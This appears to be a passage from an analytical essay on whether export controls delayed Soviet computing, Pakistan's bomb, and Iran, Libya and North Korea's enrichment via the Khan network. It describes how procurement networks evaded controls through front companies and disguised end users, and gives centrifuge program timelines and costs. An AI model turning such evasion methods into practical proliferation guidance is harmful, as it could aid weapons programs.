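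Enforcement was also poorly targeted. Customs officers spent a lot of time on cheap, widely available goods. "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs," one American officer stationed abroad told the panel. If officers had put the same effort into chipmaking equipment, the controls might have delayed the Soviet Union longer.

### Toshiba-Kongsberg

In the most famous breach of CoCom's rules, the Soviet Union acquired several high-precision milling machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine. The National Academies date the acquisition to late 1983 and early 1984. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied the computer controls. Soviet factories used the machines to mass-produce quieter submarine propellers.

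Galeev and Sastry explain that the Japanese trade ministry listed the machines as an older model that CoCom did not control, and its Norwegian counterpart listed the machines' controllers as spare parts for a civilian facility. The sellers did not use a chain of front companies. When the deal came to light, the United States punished both suppliers. Galeev and Sastry think the punishment was so harsh partly because the United States was already worried about competition from Japan, and partly because the sale was so brazen.

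The harm from the sale is disputed. Merton doubts the $30 billion damage estimate, but the Academies' 1991 panel called the case perhaps the most damaging illegal sale of the decade. The panel found that the new propellers made it substantially harder for the United States to detect and track Soviet ships and submarines.

Both views can be right, since the damage could be serious without costing $30 billion. The sale is some of the better evidence that CoCom's controls could delay Soviet programs. The Soviet navy wanted quiet propellers, but its factories apparently could not make enough of them until they got a few particular machines, so the controls had probably been holding them back.

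The Academies' 1987 panel called such machines keystone equipment because a few of them let a factory make large quantities of something else. Smuggling a few was therefore worth the trouble, while a few smuggled computers would do much less for the Soviet computer industry.

### Planning, secrecy and copying

The CIA's 1985 assessment lists many reasons for the Soviet lag, but Western export controls are not among them. Most of the reasons stem from how the Soviet economy worked.

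Soviet factory managers had production quotas to meet. Introducing a new computer meant stopping the line, training workers and risking the quota, with little reward for success. Quality also suffered because the plan counted units. Separate institutes designed the computers, and sometimes a factory couldn't make them, so the engineers had to start again. Customers had no good way to report faults. Secrecy prevented one group from learning what another had already solved. Some officials also worried that computers would weaken the state's control over information, so they restricted who could use them.

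The Yerevan factory is a useful case because the supplier did not refuse to sell. A Japanese firm built a complete plant there to make plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that withstands radiation well, and handed it over in December 1976. The contract included enough documentation for the Soviet Union to build more plants. In its first 18 months the factory produced less than eight million bits of memory, under 5 percent of its rated capacity of 120 million bits a year. The CIA's sources blamed poor-quality Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. By then the technology was also out of date, and the Japanese firm had stopped making it in the year of the handover.

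The Yerevan factory had almost everything an embargo would normally withhold and still did badly, so the problem was not just access to Western equipment. But it is only one factory, and any new plant takes time to start up.

Galeev and Sastry describe similar waste after the computers arrived. Soviet archives show ministries and factories bidding against one another for the same machines. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all want the same IBM computer. CoCom made such computers scarce, and this competition made the shortage worse.

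From around the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies also chose to copy, basing their main line of mainframes, known as Ryad, on IBM's. This was sensible in some ways, because IBM had already proved that the designs worked, and the bloc could run IBM's programs instead of writing most of its own. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland all built models in the series.

The Soviet Union could not start copying a machine until IBM had finished it. The first Ryad family appeared seven to eight years after the IBM machines it copied. The second lagged by the same amount, despite the experience gained from the first. The Academies' 1987 panel thought that relying on outdated Western equipment might even have widened the gap, particularly in computing.

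Copying also delayed Soviet chips. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team needed one to four years to work out how to copy an American microprocessor. In the cases it could date, the Soviet copies came out four to seven years after the originals. So a good part of the lag came from the copying itself, and changing export controls would not have removed that part while Soviet engineers kept copying.

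Copying chips was also getting harder. A newer chip could have hundreds of thousands of connections to trace, and the copier still had to master the process for making it. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987) reports experts' view that the usual Soviet answer, a crash program to acquire and copy, would be of limited value for dense chips.

Designing computers at home was not obviously faster, though. The Elbrus-1, an ambitious Soviet machine from the 1970s, had some similarities to an American computer first delivered in 1970. Its successor, the Elbrus-2, was supposed to be the first Soviet supercomputer. Engineers were discussing it by 1977, but a Soviet scientist said that none had been produced by September 1983.

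### The case for the controls

Soviet collectors could get Western chips fairly easily, so refusing to sell sample chips achieved very little. According to the Gates white paper, most Soviet chips were based on a Western original, and one copy of an Intel chip had the American part number in its name.

The National Academies explained that someone copying a dense chip can't tell from the chip how to manufacture it. Manufacturing takes precise equipment, pure materials and a lot of practice. American firms needed considerable time to duplicate a product at their own foreign subsidiaries, even with all the equipment and every detail of the process, and Soviet factories had less of both.

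If controls did delay Soviet computing, they most likely did so by restricting chipmaking equipment. The equipment is harder to smuggle than chips, which fit in a pocket, because each factory needs many large machines and making chips in volume takes a lot of factories.

Soviet chip designs show signs of this problem. The CIA noticed that an unusual number of Soviet microprocessors divided the work among several simpler chips instead of using one. Single chips were cheaper, smaller and more reliable, but they were harder to make, and the CIA blamed weak Soviet manufacturing. Some Soviet designs even divided the work this way with a type of chip for which the approach was so inefficient that no Western or Japanese firm would have used it. The Soviet Union could make its own processors, but they were worse than foreign ones.

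The CIA also thought that more imports would have helped the Soviet Union. It wrote in 1985 that a complete factory, or detailed production know-how, would let the country narrow a specific gap at least temporarily. The experts it consulted in 1986 thought even modest Soviet progress would be in danger if the country cut back much on Western technology. If imports narrowed the gap, refusing some of them must have kept it wider.

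But the embargo on factory equipment leaked too. The Gates white paper counts more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that the Soviet Union acquired between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, yet the industry was still years behind. That count alone doesn't show whether the embargo held the industry back. The industry might have caught up with several times as much equipment and proper support from the manufacturers, or the extra equipment might have ended up like the Yerevan plant.

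Asia Times (2022) makes the much stronger claim that the export controls of the 1980s crippled Soviet and then Russian chipmaking. It contrasts this with China, whose electronics industry the United States openly helped. CoCom did come to treat China more leniently, but China was also reforming its economy, and in 1986 the CIA's experts doubted that the Soviet Union would change even as much as China already had. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the help from that of the reforms. The claim also needs an explanation for why Russian chipmakers were still struggling nearly thirty years after CoCom closed.

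Galeev and Sastry also judge that CoCom "worked", despite its leaks. They explain this partly by the Soviet Union's lack of access to foreign engineers and their tacit knowledge. That would have made smuggled equipment less useful. CoCom was not the only cause of this isolation, however, since the Soviet government did much to isolate its own scientists.

The answer also depends on whether "behind" refers to the computers Soviet factories could make, which is what the CIA measured, or the computers Soviet users had. Without CoCom, Soviet ministries could have bought American computers, and many users would have had better machines almost immediately. Soviet factories might have improved with better tools, or they might have lost their customers to IBM. So CoCom probably did more to keep good computers away from Soviet users than to keep Soviet engineers from learning to build them.

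### Why military projects lost less

Soviet defense projects were CoCom's main target, but they were also the best protected from shortages. They had first claim on the best components and could borrow civilian scientists, who sometimes agreed only to get access to good equipment. They also needed fewer computers, since a missile program uses far fewer than an economy does. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority, low-volume projects, and that civilian users and the East European allies would face shortages.

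Designers could also work around unreliable parts. Soviet intercontinental missiles used three computers for a job that American missiles did with one. Individual computers failed in flight tests, but the CIA knew of no test in which the whole system had failed. Soviet weapons also tended to be simpler, so they could work with less capable electronics. The CIA suspected that designers kept them simple partly out of tradition and partly because they knew what their computers could do.

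Spying helped more with weapons than with commercial chips. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved them five years in developing a new aircraft radar. But the Gates white paper found that the Soviets still took about as long to field an advanced weapon, and the stolen technology mainly made the weapons better.

A US intelligence estimate, reproduced in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the technology available for future Soviet military systems about five years behind the West's, but some important areas of computing as much as 15 years behind. The Academies' 1987 panel found that many Soviet weapons already in the field were as modern as Western ones. Western armies often used older electronics than Western businesses did, which made the armies easier to keep up with.

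Some military projects did need the best computers. The CIA was reasonably confident that the Soviet lag had delayed, weakened or prevented systems that had to process huge amounts of data quickly, such as missile defense and large command networks. Extra money and priority could not make up for the lack of a supercomputer. In *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense* (1985), Stuart Gannes warned that microelectronics might force Moscow to divert vastly more resources from the civilian economy to the military. If so, the military would shield itself from the embargo largely with resources taken from civilians.

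### How long was the delay?

None of these studies gives the delay in years. The National Academies' 1987 panel accepted that the controls had made some goods arrive late, but said nobody knew how much this had delayed advanced weapons.

A study the Defense Department sponsored in 1985 examined 79 important export applications, most of which the government had refused. It estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years. The study didn't check whether Soviet buyers had got the same technology elsewhere or could have used it. The Academies' panel asked for the supporting data but did not receive it.

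There is also no good period before the embargo to compare with, because CoCom was already in place when transistors began to transform electronics in the 1950s. The gap still sets a rough upper limit on the delay. Unless the Soviet Union would have overtaken the United States with free access to Western technology, the controls can't have delayed its semiconductor industry by more than the eight or nine years it was behind in 1986. The evidence on management and copying suggests that the actual delay was much shorter. The controls probably did cause some delay, though, because Soviet factories depended so much on Western equipment.

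| Question | Soviet computing |
|---|---|
| When did the program begin? | No single date; the industry developed under the embargo |
| When did denial begin to bite? | CoCom began work in January 1950, but the first effect on computing is hard to date |
| When did it reach its goal? | It never caught up; it was still at least 5 to 10 years behind in most key technologies in 1990 |
| What is the best published estimate of the delay? | None in years; the closest is the CIA's 1986 gap of eight to nine years in semiconductors, with controls "possibly" a factor |
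| What else slowed it? | Central planning, secrecy, poor quality control, reliance on copying, and competition between Soviet agencies |

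## How long did suppliers hold up Pakistan's bomb?

Pakistan decided to build a nuclear bomb in 1972, could probably have assembled one by about 1985, and first tested one in May 1998. In 1981 a US official estimated that supplier denials had delayed its uranium enrichment by about two years. Nobody has made a similar estimate of how long CoCom delayed Soviet computing. The two-year figure is plausible, though the official showed no calculation, and it leaves out plutonium, for which Pakistan had to wait much longer.

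### The plutonium route

Pakistan lost a war with India in 1971. The next year its new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gathered the country's top scientists at Multan and ordered them to build a bomb. They started with plutonium, which forms in the fuel of a working reactor, so they needed a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Pakistan already had a Canadian power reactor at Karachi, but the IAEA inspected it. In 1973 Bhutto's government began negotiating with a French firm for a reprocessing plant, planned for Chashma.

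In December 1975, American analysts estimated that Pakistan could have a plutonium bomb as early as 1978 if it had access to such a plant, according to the National Security Archive's *Nationalistic Pakistani Officials Insisted That Their Country had an "Unfettered Right"* (2010).

France then reconsidered the sale and proposed changing the plant so that the plutonium would come out mixed with uranium and be useless for weapons. General Zia, who had overthrown Bhutto in July 1977, rejected the change, which convinced the French that he wanted a bomb. The United States had opposed the sale for years and had cut off development aid to Pakistan over it in September 1977. US officials learned in May 1978 that France would withdraw, and Pakistan announced the cancellation that August.

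Pakistan tried to finish the plant without France, seeking help in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid, but made little progress. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* quotes a description of the site as an "empty shell" that stayed that way for decades. The Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan Nuclear Milestones, 1955-2009* lists a plant at Chashma as nearing completion only in 2007.

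Pakistan got its weapons plutonium elsewhere. By June 2000, 22 years after France withdrew, it was reportedly separating plutonium at New Labs, a smaller reprocessing plant in Rawalpindi, using fuel from a new reactor at Khushab that no one inspected.

The cancellation didn't cause all of that 22-year delay, because Pakistan had another way to reprocess fuel long before 2000. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Andrew Koch and Jennifer Topping, 1997) reports that work on New Labs began in 1976, using a French design, and that Pakistan ran the first trials there as early as 1982. But Pakistan lacked used fuel that inspectors weren't watching. The Khushab reactor, which it built with secret Chinese help, didn't start up until April 1998.

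The effect of cancelling the French plant depends on what Pakistan would have done with the Karachi fuel, which the CIA noted in April 1978 the plant was the right size to handle. If Pakistan had been willing to divert that fuel and risk getting caught, the plant might have given it plutonium in the early 1980s, and the cancellation delayed it by many years. If not, the plant would have been of no use until Khushab opened, and the cancellation caused very little delay.

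Suppliers' restraint as a whole probably explains more of the wait than the cancellation alone, since suppliers also insisted on inspecting the reactors they sold, and Canada stopped providing fuel and spare parts for the Karachi reactor in 1976. Pakistan also had less reason to hurry once it could make bombs from uranium.

### The uranium route

The uranium route began with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist in the Netherlands. From May 1972 he worked for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment consortium. He offered his services to Bhutto in September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test. Later that year he was assigned to translate secret German centrifuge designs and had 16 days of unsupervised access to them, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005).

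Dutch officials grew suspicious of Khan and had him moved to other work in October 1975. In December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan had already started buying parts from Urenco's suppliers that August. In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory, which first enriched uranium, on a small scale, in April 1978.

None of this attracted much attention in Washington. Until 1978, US intelligence assumed that Pakistan would use plutonium. A CIA study from April 1978, the month of Khan's first success, concluded that even a crude Pakistani bomb was "probably many years away" and didn't consider enrichment.

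Khan bought his factory in pieces. Pakistani scientists and officers posing as diplomats did much of the buying, from hundreds of companies in at least twenty countries. *Pakistan's Bomb*, in The Nation, quotes letters Khan wrote in 1978 and 1979 to a Pakistani engineer in Canada. In June 1978 he was pleased that a shipment of centrifuge parts had arrived. Over the next few months he reported equipment from Switzerland, help from Japan, a visiting German team, and a colleague back from training in the United States.

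Pakistan's purchase of frequency converters, or inverters, gave the project away. In the summer of 1978 a member of Parliament asked why the British subsidiary of an American company, Emerson Electric, was selling Pakistan the type that Britain used in its own enrichment program. By the autumn Britain had stopped the shipments. Khan blamed a German supplier who had lost out on an order and tipped off the British. But Pakistan already had some of the converters, and it soon learned to copy them.

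### Three hundred approaches

In early November 1978, Britain told other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group that it had found a "potentially serious loophole" in export law. The group's trigger list left out frequency converters, so Britain had put its own controls on them and asked the others to do the same. A few days later, the United States warned twelve governments about Chashma, adding that Pakistan was trying to buy converters and had begun designing a nuclear explosive.

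Most governments promised to help. The Dutch foreign minister was especially cooperative, probably because Khan had got his blueprints in the Netherlands. Swedish officials were uneasy about controlling goods that weren't on the export control list.

West Germany was the most reluctant supplier to cooperate. One of its diplomats doubted that Pakistan wanted a bomb and worried about headlines announcing a US and German nuclear boycott. He was confident that his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought a lot of dual-use equipment there. The Wilson Center account attributes this reluctance partly to a wish to protect exports. Britain had economic concerns too. Douglas Hurd, a Foreign Office minister, replied to a request for more centrifuge controls in August 1979 by stressing that Britain should keep them to a minimum for the sake of its economy, according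 to a summary in *Pages 35-36 from FCO 96959* (2023).

Washington and London also chose not to ask some possible suppliers. They held off on asking Israel, South Korea and Taiwan because those governments might have refused or told Pakistan. Britain did not want to approach the Soviet Union about converters because it was unsure which side Moscow would take. The State Department put off approaching China because it did not believe China would help Pakistan get a bomb.

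The Americans then kept trying to block orders case by case. When intelligence officers learned of one, diplomats would ask the seller's government to stop it. Williamson (1981), in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*, counted about 300 such approaches in three years, mostly in Western Europe. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he worked, had initiated nearly all of them.

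The campaign was meant to slow the program, not stop it completely. Pakistan was short of engineers and skilled technicians, so the Americans wanted to make it build things that it would rather have bought. An engineer working on a part that a Swiss firm could have delivered couldn't work on something else.

Supplier governments had some impressive successes. In early 1979 France stopped a company from shipping 9,000 of the 10,000 centrifuge parts on order. Swiss officials seized about 500 centrifuge rotors, the first batch of an order for about 6,500. West Germany tightened its control of converters, though only after the United States had approached it several times. Pakistan had to buy through front companies in Europe, Canada and the Middle East, which was slower and more expensive.

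### Where the two years come from

Williamson wrote that these difficulties had together caused "a delay of approximately two years" in enrichment. He gave examples of blocked orders but didn't say how much delay each one caused or when Pakistan would have finished without them. His agency was also assessing its own campaign.

The figure is quite high, given that the campaign had been running for about 33 months when he wrote. If Pakistan had already lost two years, it had made only about nine months' worth of progress since November 1978. That could be true if a few missing parts were holding up everything else. He may also have been counting time he expected Pakistan to lose later, or delays from earlier refusals.

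The CIA was more pessimistic at the start. In December 1978 it warned that the suppliers' "best efforts" had not been enough and that Pakistan might soon get the main parts it still lacked. A month later it thought export controls could only "marginally complicate" the program, because Pakistan probably already had the essential designs and expertise.

These views conflict less than they seem to. The CIA was writing before nearly all of the 300 approaches were made, so it couldn't have known how well they would work. It was also judging whether controls would stop Pakistan, and Williamson agreed that they hadn't. But "marginally" is hard to reconcile with a two-year delay.

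The CIA's forecasts provide a rough check on Williamson's estimate. In early 1979, US intelligence thought Pakistan could test a uranium bomb by 1983, but that 1984 was more likely. Khan later claimed that his laboratory reached weapons-grade enrichment in early 1983 and that Pakistan had a bomb ready in 1984. Koch and Topping date the start of his main plant, at Kahuta, to 1984. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Pakistan-China* (1985) cites reports that Pakistan acquired a weapon in October 1985. So by the American forecast, Pakistan may have been on time or up to about two years late. This fits both Williamson's estimate and no delay. The forecasters knew about the campaign and may already have allowed for some of its effects.

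Khan's letters are better evidence that the controls hurt the program. In the spring of 1979 he wrote that his team was working without a day off so the factory could start by the end of the year. He complained, using "food" as code for supplies, that "from everywhere our food is being stopped." If Koch and Topping's date for Kahuta is right, he missed his target by more than four years.

Denial can't explain the whole delay, since project leaders usually underestimate how long the work will take. The stolen designs were also incomplete, and Khan's engineers had to solve some problems that the Dutch had already solved. Two years is a reasonable guess for the delay due to missing parts, but one year or three would fit the evidence about as well.

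The denial campaign might have been less effective against a simpler, home-grown centrifuge. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that suppliers can control. Khan instead copied a sophisticated European machine, which made him dependent on European parts.

### Help from China

In 1974 China promised to help Pakistan with a nuclear explosion, and in 1976 it made a more conditional offer of weapons technology, according to US intelligence quoted in Rediff (2013). The State Department was therefore probably already wrong about China two years before it decided not to worry about Chinese help.

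Khan's account is the most detailed. Deccan Herald reports his claim that he briefed Chinese weapons officials on European centrifuges while in Beijing for Mao's funeral in 1976, and that Pakistani experts later helped build an enrichment plant in China. In return, Pakistan reportedly got a bomb design and weapons-grade uranium. Laufer dates the design to the early 1980s. Khan had reasons to boast, but other evidence supports parts of his story. When Libya gave up its weapons program, it turned over design documents from Pakistan that contained Chinese text.

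American officials only gradually came to believe that China was helping Pakistan. They had no hard evidence when the CIA reviewed the question in December 1979 (*A Review of the Evidence of Chinese Involvement in Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, 1979). By 1983 the State Department believed that China had helped Pakistan produce bomb material and possibly design a weapon (Unredacted, *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed*, 2009). Chinese officials denied helping or avoided the question through three US administrations (National Security Archive, 2004).

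Getting a bomb design from abroad saves time only if the lack of a design is holding up the program. Pakistan's enrichment plant wasn't working properly until 1983 or 1984, and its scientists could work on a weapon in the meantime. The CIA judged in 1983 that Pakistan could build a bomb without China, but that Chinese designs and test data might be crucial to its confidence in an untested weapon. That confidence mattered a lot because Pakistan didn't test a weapon until 1998.

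Weapons-grade uranium would have saved Pakistan more time. If China supplied enough for a bomb, Pakistan could have built one before Kahuta produced anything. The two-year delay Williamson claimed would then not have delayed its first weapon, though it would still have delayed its ability to build more.

China's help made the clearest difference on the plutonium route. Pakistan had no reactor exempt from inspections, and the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group wouldn't sell it one. China helped Pakistan build one at Khushab and allegedly supplied 40 tons of heavy water, which the reactor needed.

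### After Afghanistan

In April 1979 the United States suspended economic and military aid to Pakistan over its enrichment program. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets. CIA analysts reported that Pakistani officials now thought the United States was "reconciled" to their getting a bomb. In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to $3.2 billion in aid over five years.

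The aid continued even after the State Department found "unambiguous evidence" that Pakistan was pursuing nuclear weapons, according to a June 1983 memo reported by the Los Angeles Times (1992). The United States didn't cut off military aid again until 1990, when Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and President Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no bomb.

This probably made the bomb less costly for Zia, but it didn't end the effort to deny Pakistan supplies. American diplomats were still asking suppliers to block Pakistani orders in 1981 and 1982, though some orders got through, according to the archive's summary of *summaries of State Dept cable traffic during 1981-1982 relating to demarches* (Jones, 1982). In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to raise the program with Zia in secret.

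Restored aid may also have shortened the delay less directly. European governments had shown "little enthusiasm" for a tougher line even in November 1979, when Pakistan was still under US sanctions. They had even less reason to turn away Pakistani customers once the US was sending Pakistan billions of dollars. Aid also freed up money for Pakistan to spend elsewhere. No one has worked out how much time any of this saved.

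It is unclear how much longer continued sanctions would have delayed Pakistan's bomb. Arthur Hummel, the US ambassador in Islamabad, thought in March 1979 that supplier controls would only "buy time". In his view, Pakistan would give up the bomb only if someone guaranteed its security against India.

### One plant and many parts

Suppliers stopped the French plant at Chashma almost completely but could only slow purchases of centrifuge parts, partly because the parts had more sellers. Only one company was building Chashma, and it answered to one government. The United States had to persuade France once, and France then had good reasons of its own to stay out. Companies in many countries sold centrifuge parts, so when one government refused, Khan's buyers could try another country.

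A reprocessing plant is also hard to disguise. It was on the trigger list, everyone knew what it was for, and the site was easy to find. Two French engineers who stayed on at Chashma told their government what was happening there. By contrast, a frequency converter looks like ordinary industrial equipment. Officials had to discover the order, then work out what it was for, then persuade a government to stop a sale that was often legal. The goods could reach Pakistan before they finished.

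A partial cutoff is also much less effective against parts than against a whole plant. Pakistan couldn't finish the plant that France left partly built, but when France stopped 9,000 parts out of 10,000, Pakistan could still use or study the other 1,000. It needed only a few frequency converters to learn how to make its own.

The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the Chashma cancellation, since Pakistan already had another route to the bomb and needed the plant less than it needed centrifuges. It might have tried harder to finish the plant if Khan had failed. Still, the reactor at Khushab suggests that large installations are harder to get without a foreign supplier. Pakistan struggled to get that reactor too, and succeeded only when China was willing to help.

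| Question | Plutonium route | Uranium route |
|---|---|---|
| When did the program begin? | 1972 | 1975, with the first purchases of parts |
| When did denial begin to bite? | 1976, when Canada stopped supplying the Karachi reactor; France withdrew in 1978 | Autumn 1978, when Britain stopped shipments of frequency converters |
| When did it reach its goal? | About 2000 | Enough for a bomb by the mid-1980s; tests in May 1998 |
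| What is the best published estimate of the delay? | None in years | About two years in enrichment, by Williamson in 1981, with no calculation |
| What else slowed it? | Limited technical skills, and less urgency once the uranium route worked | Shortage of engineers, and gaps in the stolen designs |

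## Did the Khan network defeat the controls?

Khan's network evaded Western export controls for more than fifteen years. After supplying Pakistan, it sold centrifuge equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, until the United States and Britain exposed it in 2003. But there is no good evidence that any of the three got a bomb sooner because of the network. Some may have lost time by buying from Khan instead of building simpler centrifuges themselves.

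### From importer to exporter

By the mid-1980s Khan knew which companies made centrifuge parts and how to get the parts out of Europe. According to Laufer, he then reportedly began ordering twice as many as Pakistan needed. His laboratory was also replacing its first centrifuge, the P-1, with a faster one, the P-2, which left him with old P-1 parts to sell. Western intelligence agencies apparently failed to notice because they believed he was still buying only for Pakistan.

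Many of the middlemen were old contacts of Khan's. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) describes a group of his former colleagues, European engineers who had worked for Urenco's suppliers and later set up their own consulting companies. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, became Khan's chief lieutenant, and the network shipped parts through front companies there.

Later the network also moved some manufacturing to countries with weak controls. In December 2001 Tahir signed a $13 million contract with a Malaysian engineering firm for 25,000 centrifuge components. The firm's representatives said they had thought the parts were for Dubai's oil and gas industry. Braun and Chyba point out that nothing stopped a European consultant from advising a company in Dubai or a workshop in Malaysia, as long as someone disguised the purpose well enough.

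Khan's laboratory was fairly open about its work. From 1987 it published technical papers containing details that the United States and Europe would normally have kept secret, and in 1999 the Pakistani government advertised its procedures for exporting nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. An Iraqi memo suggests that Khan offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment in 1990, but Iraq seems to have turned him down because it suspected a sting.

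### Iran

Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) report in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. By 1995 Khan had reportedly shipped it more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies, including two containers of surplus Pakistani equipment for which Iran paid about $3 million. Braun and Chyba cite a report that by then Iran had assembled 500 working P-1 machines from these shipments and parts it had bought elsewhere or made itself.

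Progress after that was slow. Iran later admitted that it had run small tests with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. Outsiders revealed its plant at Natanz in August 2002, and a year later Iran began testing ten machines there as a cascade, a group of centrifuges connected so that each stage enriches the uranium further. In April 2006, about 19 years after the first purchase, it began testing its first complete cascade, of 164 machines, and produced a tiny amount of low-enriched uranium.

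Diplomacy accounts for a little over two of those years, because Iran suspended enrichment from November 2003 to January 2006. The other 17 or so are harder to explain. Kemp, in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), blames what Khan sold Iran, which was incomplete drawings of the same difficult machine that Pakistan had started with. Montgomery adds that Iran recognized the design was poor but could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009.

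The purchases also helped expose the program. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at Iranian sites. Iran said the traces had come with the equipment, thereby admitting that it had bought the equipment abroad. Foreign governments had detected the program by January 1991, and Kemp says they used this early warning to obstruct Iranian purchases.

Khan therefore probably did not save Iran much time. Kemp says that Iran already had a centrifuge program before it dealt with Khan, and thinks such programs would almost certainly have succeeded on their own. Nobody can check this, but Iran took 12 years to get from the first drawings to its first admitted test with gas, which doesn't look like a shortcut. Iran did eventually build centrifuges on a large scale. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, puts the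 total at 19,000 in 2014.

### Libya

Libya wanted something closer to a finished plant. Deliveries began in 1997 with 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 Libya received two P-2 machines as samples and ordered parts for 10,000. Each machine has about 100 parts, so the order was for roughly a million parts. Libya also got 1.87 tons of uranium gas in 2001, from either North Korea or Pakistan, and soon afterwards the blueprints for a bomb. Braun and Chyba estimate that the network earned about $100 million from Libya.

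Most of what Libya ordered from the Khan network never arrived. By 2000 British and American intelligence knew that Khan was supplying Libya, and had infiltrated the network so thoroughly that they could follow parts from the Malaysian factory. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, bound for Libya. Laufer says it was carrying components for 1,000 centrifuges, while Braun and Chyba say several thousand. Libya renounced its weapons program that December. The following March the same ship delivered one more container of centrifuge parts, which Libya reported to the Americans and the IAEA.

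After six years as Khan's customer, Libya still had no working enrichment plant, but it had probably done no better on its own. Kemp cites a US commission's finding that Libya's program went undetected for about 16 years, which would mean it began in the mid-1980s, more than a decade before Khan's first delivery. Kemp generally thinks states can build centrifuges without help, but in MIT News' *3 Questions* he says Libya's political and bureaucratic institutions seem to have held the program back.

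So buying may have been Libya's only realistic route to an enrichment plant, and the interception could have delayed it by many years. But this was mainly an intelligence success, because export officials didn't stop the parts from leaving Malaysia or passing through Dubai. Libya might also have given up the program without the seizure. It had approached Britain in March 2003, seven months earlier, after years of negotiations over lifting sanctions. Montgomery suggests the program may have been meant partly as a bargaining chip.

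### North Korea

Khan supplied North Korea with centrifuge drawings and equipment, apparently in exchange for the design of a North Korean missile, which went to Pakistan. He visited the country at least 13 times. The transfers probably began around 1997, but the dates are very uncertain.

North Korean agents also ordered British-made tubes from a German company, enough for about 4,000 centrifuges. They sent a shipment with papers naming a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the customer, but the authorities tracked the ship and stopped it in Egypt in April 2003.

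Montgomery thinks North Korea chose better than Khan's other customers. It based its program on the P-2 centrifuge and quickly moved to making the parts at home, probably by 2009. Khan's help may have saved some time on enrichment, although no one knows how long North Korea would have taken alone. It did not bring forward the country's first nuclear test, in 2006, because that test used plutonium.

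### Kemp's case against supply controls

If Khan's network helped so little, closing it down would not make centrifuges much harder to get. Kemp goes further and argues that supply controls can no longer stop a state from building them, even one with no black market to buy from.

His argument is about basic centrifuges, by which he means the small, simple kind that Soviet engineers and captured German and Austrian scientists perfected in 1953. Each one enriches less uranium than the European machine Khan copied, so a plant needs more of them, but they are far easier to make.

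This design spread because the United States published it. After the Soviet Union released Gernot Zippe, one of the captured scientists, he came to America and rebuilt the machine under a government contract. The government made his reports public between 1958 and 1960. It then tried to get centrifuge research classified throughout the West, but the reports had already been widely distributed. Over the next two decades Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil started programs, nearly all of them working from Zippe's reports.

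Kemp counts 20 countries that have acquired centrifuges, 17 of which began with simple machines. Fourteen (13 in Jenkins's summary of the article) developed them to a level suitable for weapons without foreign help. On average it took 25 months, give or take 11, to get a centrifuge ready for mass production.

The American and British programs of 1960 each had no more than 15 technical staff, who began with almost no relevant knowledge, and each took about 15 months. Australia's program was the slowest at almost six years, but it started with three people and never had more than six. Kemp estimates that a factory could then make about 5,000 machines in a year, enough to produce roughly one bomb's worth of uranium annually. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a passage from his article that puts the cost of a plant at as little as $20 million in 2014.

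Kemp thinks export controls don't help much against such a program because the basic machine needs few if any of the goods on the control lists. Governments can use "catch-all" controls to block unlisted goods if they believe the buyer is working on a weapon. But they have to know about the program first, and centrifuge plants are easy to hide. The United States learned of the Soviet Union's centrifuge plants about 34 years after the first one opened. Even when governments know about a program, they may disagree about whether it is meant for weapons.

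Kemp concludes that none of the supply-side options "appear to offer any hope of success". He wants governments to do more to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as threats from neighbors and the prestige of having a bomb.

Kemp's history is good evidence that a small, competent team can build a basic centrifuge quickly, but weaker evidence that nearly any state can. Most of the countries that did it alone were industrialized or already had large nuclear programs, and averaging only the successful programs leaves out those that floundered. Kemp replies that machine tools, computers and published information have all improved since the 1960s. This is true, but these improvements don't help a badly run ministry manage its engineers.

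The history is also a weak test of export controls, because most of the programs began before the Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines in 1978, and long before its dual-use list of 1992. Kemp's claim that today's controls would not have stopped them is a technical judgment about what the machines need. The dates alone can't show this, but he may well be right, since he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries.

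### Why Khan's customers were slow

Kemp's 25 months covers only the development of a machine, so it isn't directly comparable with the 19 years Iran took to run 164 machines. Adding his year for mass production gives about three years, which is still far less than Iran took.

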